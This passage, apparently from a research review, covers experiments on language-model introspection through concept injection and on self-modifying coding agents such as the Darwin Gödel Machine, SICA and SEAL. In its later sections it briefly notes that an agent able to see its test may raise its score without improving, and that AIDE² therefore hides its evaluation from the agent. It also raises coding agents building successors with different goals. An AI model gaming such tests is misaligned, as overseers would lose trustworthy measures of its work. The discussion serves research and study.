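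Models also had some control over their activations. When a model was asked to think about aquariums while writing out an unrelated sentence, it represented aquariums internally. When it was asked not to think about aquariums, it represented them less strongly, but still more than usual. People who are told not to think about a white bear have similar trouble. This is at most a weak form of override, since the instruction came from the experimenter and the unwanted activity didn't stop.

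### Follow-ups and controls

Other researchers repeated the injection experiment on open models, where they could examine the whole network. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two of the largest. At the best layer, Qwen detected an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama on 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%.

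Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If it had partial access to the concept, one would expect more related guesses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but mostly guess what it is.

The controls also show that the effect is fragile. With a strong injection at one layer, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and detecting Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It reported injections into itself more often than either, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain those reports at that layer. At many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

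Prompt wording also affects accuracy. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving a Llama model a document about how introspection might work lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while similar information helped Qwen models.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) ran a harder test by adding trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt that said the model was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. Two models that could tell injections from normal trials often labelled these trials as injections too. When given "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, Llama 70B did little better than chance and still favoured "injection", while Qwen 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

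The models might therefore be detecting that a situation is odd without being able to tell what makes it odd. Singh and colleagues don't claim that models are incapable of introspection, and think that training could probably teach them to distinguish between the causes.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the model Gemma 3 27B detects concepts injected into its activations, and the findings make its reports of injections look less accidental. Certain features of the network normally promote the answer "no", and an injection activates features earlier in the network that suppress them. Naming the injected concept depends largely on other parts of the network. Before the final stages of training, the detection circuit was absent, and the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

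*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes experiments that altered a model's hidden activations at different positions while keeping the visible text the same. It identifies components that affected whether the model reported an intervention and which position it picked. Reporting the position gives more information than reporting only that an intervention occurred, but it is still far from an agent examining its reasons for a decision.

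### What should count as introspection

Some of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini said, among other things, that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. They don't count this as introspection, because the description most likely came from what human writers say about writing poems.

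"Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?" counts one case as introspection. Gemini was run at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. It had no direct access to the setting, but it examined its own replies, found them consistent and unsurprising, and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. The paper counts this as introspection because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the estimate, so the estimate was causally connected to the setting it described.

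Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but not by introspection, since anyone else could read the thermometer too. The paper proposes that a system introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

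They also showed that the temperature reports were unreliable. Models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging that of other models.

Lindsey's requirements are stricter in a different way. A report must be accurate, depend on the internal state, and not rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also somehow represent the state *as* its own before reporting it. If stimulating some neurons makes a model finish "I am thinking about" with "love", the model may simply have had an impulse to produce that word. Lindsey accepts that the injection experiments give only indirect evidence that models represent states as their own.

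Singh and colleagues set a similar requirement and explain why accurate reports can't show that a system meets it. A programmer could add a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network gets too large. The rule's reports might always be accurate even if the network represented nothing about itself.

Step 4 of the argument uses a broader definition, in which inspecting means getting information about one's decision procedure from within. Whether the temperature reports qualify depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. The elephant text is outside the network but inside the agent, because the scaffold keeps it in the context. An agent that reads its own transcript and finds that it often fails to run the tests has learned something useful about itself, even though anyone with the transcript could learn the same thing.

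Control doesn't seem to require knowing more about oneself than outsiders do. A driver can control a car that a mechanic understands much better. Song, Lederman and colleagues chose their stricter definition of introspection because a model's self-reports are useful only if they add to what developers can find out anyway. The definition would be an odd test of agency, because a model could stop counting as introspective without changing at all if someone invented a way to measure its activations with less computation.

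### What researchers can read from outside

Researchers who have a model's weights can record every activation as the model runs, change some of them and run it again. No model can do anything like this to itself in ordinary use. When Qwen answered "apple", only the experimenters knew the concept was something else.

Researchers can also improve a model's reports about itself from outside. When they suppressed the part of Gemma's activity associated with refusing requests, its detection rate for injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but it also reported an injection in 7.3% of trials without one. Adding a single trained vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without more false alarms, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Training may have taught the model to deny having thoughts, and so to deny detecting an injected one. If so, a model's reports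 about itself depend partly on what its developers trained it to say.

Having complete access to a model's activations doesn't mean fully understanding them. Some methods translate activations into words, often using a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that standard tests of these methods can be passed without any access to the activations of the model under study, because the surrounding text gives enough clues. The same review concludes that models can have privileged access to themselves on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

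An agent could in principle study itself with the tools researchers use. If it had a command line and a copy of its own weights, it could run the copy, record the activations and read the results as text, much as a person might study a scan of their own brain. This would give the agent information about its decision procedure, but the information would come from a copy rather than the run in progress, and the tools would limit how well the agent could understand it.

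### Systems that rewrite part of themselves

Rewriting one's own code isn't new or especially difficult. Polymorphic computer viruses do it, and Zhang and colleagues cite them as an example of self-modification that needn't improve anything. Recent AI systems try to make changes that help.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, keeps an archive of coding agents and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks an agent from the archive.
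2. The agent edits a copy of its own code. It might, for instance, add a tool for viewing part of a file.
3. The edited agent attempts a set of coding problems.
4. If the new agent works, it joins the archive and can later produce agents of its own.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) started with a simple Claude agent that solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench problems, and that agent's best descendant solved 50.0%. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out, the model's weights stayed frozen, so all the improvement came from the scaffold. People chose the test problems.

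To test whether self-modification itself made a difference, Sakana AI ran a version in which the original agent wrote every new agent, so the new agents' better coding was never used to make further improvements. Scores still rose, but they levelled off sooner than in the full system. This is good evidence that self-access can help a system perform better. However, the original agent, which scored 20.0%, could already read code, change it and check the changes, so it was an agent before self-modification made it a better programmer.

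Several other systems change their scaffolds. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) edits its own entire codebase and improved from 17% to 53% on a random selection of SWE-bench problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, since an agent with a mediocre score may still be a good starting point. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that scored 78.3%. Its agents can edit themselves after comparing their attempts at several tasks, or after studying how an agent from another line of descent handled the same task.

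These scores can't be used to rank the systems, because they used different models and different selections of problems. Much of the difference between 50.0% and 78.3% may come from the newer model.

Two systems change themselves while running. The Gödel Agent reads its current code, evaluates its performance, replaces parts of the code in memory and continues with the new version. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent as developing its own scaffold, especially its tools, while solving software problems.

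Changing weights is less common. GENOME combines and selects among small sets of adjustments to a model's weights, in a process modelled on evolution. SEAL, which researchers at MIT presented in 2025, gives the model a larger role. Given new information, the model writes its own training examples and can specify some training settings. An ordinary training program then uses these to update the model's weights. In an earlier phase, the model learns to write useful examples because the researchers reward it for those that improve its updated version's performance on a task.

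SEAL comes closest to a language model rewriting its own weights, the part of it that most resembles code. But the model never inspects its weights or chooses new values for them. It is like a person who joins a running club in order to start enjoying running. Both choose an experience they expect to change them and leave the details to a process they can't observe.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed | What decides whether a change was good |
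|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Scaffold | Weights, test problems | Scores on coding problems |
| SICA | Scaffold | Weights | Scores on coding problems |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Weights | Scores on coding problems |
| Gödel Agent | Scaffold, while running | Weights | Measured performance on its task |
| SEAL | Weights | Training program | Performance of the updated model |

### Who judges the changes

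In all of these systems, people decided what would count as an improvement, so the agents can change their methods much more freely than their goal. If a DGM agent concluded that short, readable code mattered more than passing tests, it could write such code, but its descendants would score worse and the archive would gradually fill with other agents.

Letting a model judge its own changes has worked less well. Zhang and colleagues describe studies in which a model repeatedly criticised and revised its own answers, which stopped improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often failed to correct mistakes in their reasoning and sometimes replaced good answers with worse ones. This fits the experiments on self-prediction, since a model that can't predict its own behaviour would have trouble judging whether a change would improve that behaviour.

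If the agent can see an outside test, a change may raise its score without making it better at programming. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a system called AIDE² that therefore keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation the agent can't see. This makes the changes more trustworthy, but it also takes part of the decision away from the agent.

Relying on outside evidence needn't count against an agent's control. People also rely on it to find out whether a change has done them good, and a runner is sensible to trust a stopwatch over their own impression. Unlike the DGM's agents, though, the runner can decide that speed doesn't matter and run for the company of others instead.

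### Changing oneself or writing a successor

It isn't obvious that the DGM's agents modify themselves. An agent edits a copy of its code, the copy starts up as a new agent, and the original stays in the archive with its decision procedure unchanged. This is closer to reproduction than to a change in the agent itself. The Gödel Agent is a clearer case of self-modification, because the process that makes a change then continues under the changed code.

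Whether an agent has updated itself or created another agent can depend on what happens afterwards. If an operator shuts down the old agent, starts the new one and gives it all the old one's notes and unfinished jobs, the operator's colleagues would probably say that the agent had updated itself. If the operator keeps both running, they would say that there are now two agents, even though the first agent did the same thing in each case.

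The answer also depends on what counts as the agent. In the DGM, the same frozen Claude model wrote the edits and ran inside every resulting agent. The model therefore never changed and only built itself better tools, but if the agent includes the scaffold, it produced many descendants that differed from it.

The distinction matters more when a language model helps to build the next one. A coding agent might write the program that trains a new model, choose the training data and run the tests. The new model could then have different weights, abilities and even goals, but the coding agent would behave just as it had before. Building a successor could greatly influence the world, but it wouldn't give the agent any more control over its own conduct, which is what step 4 is about.
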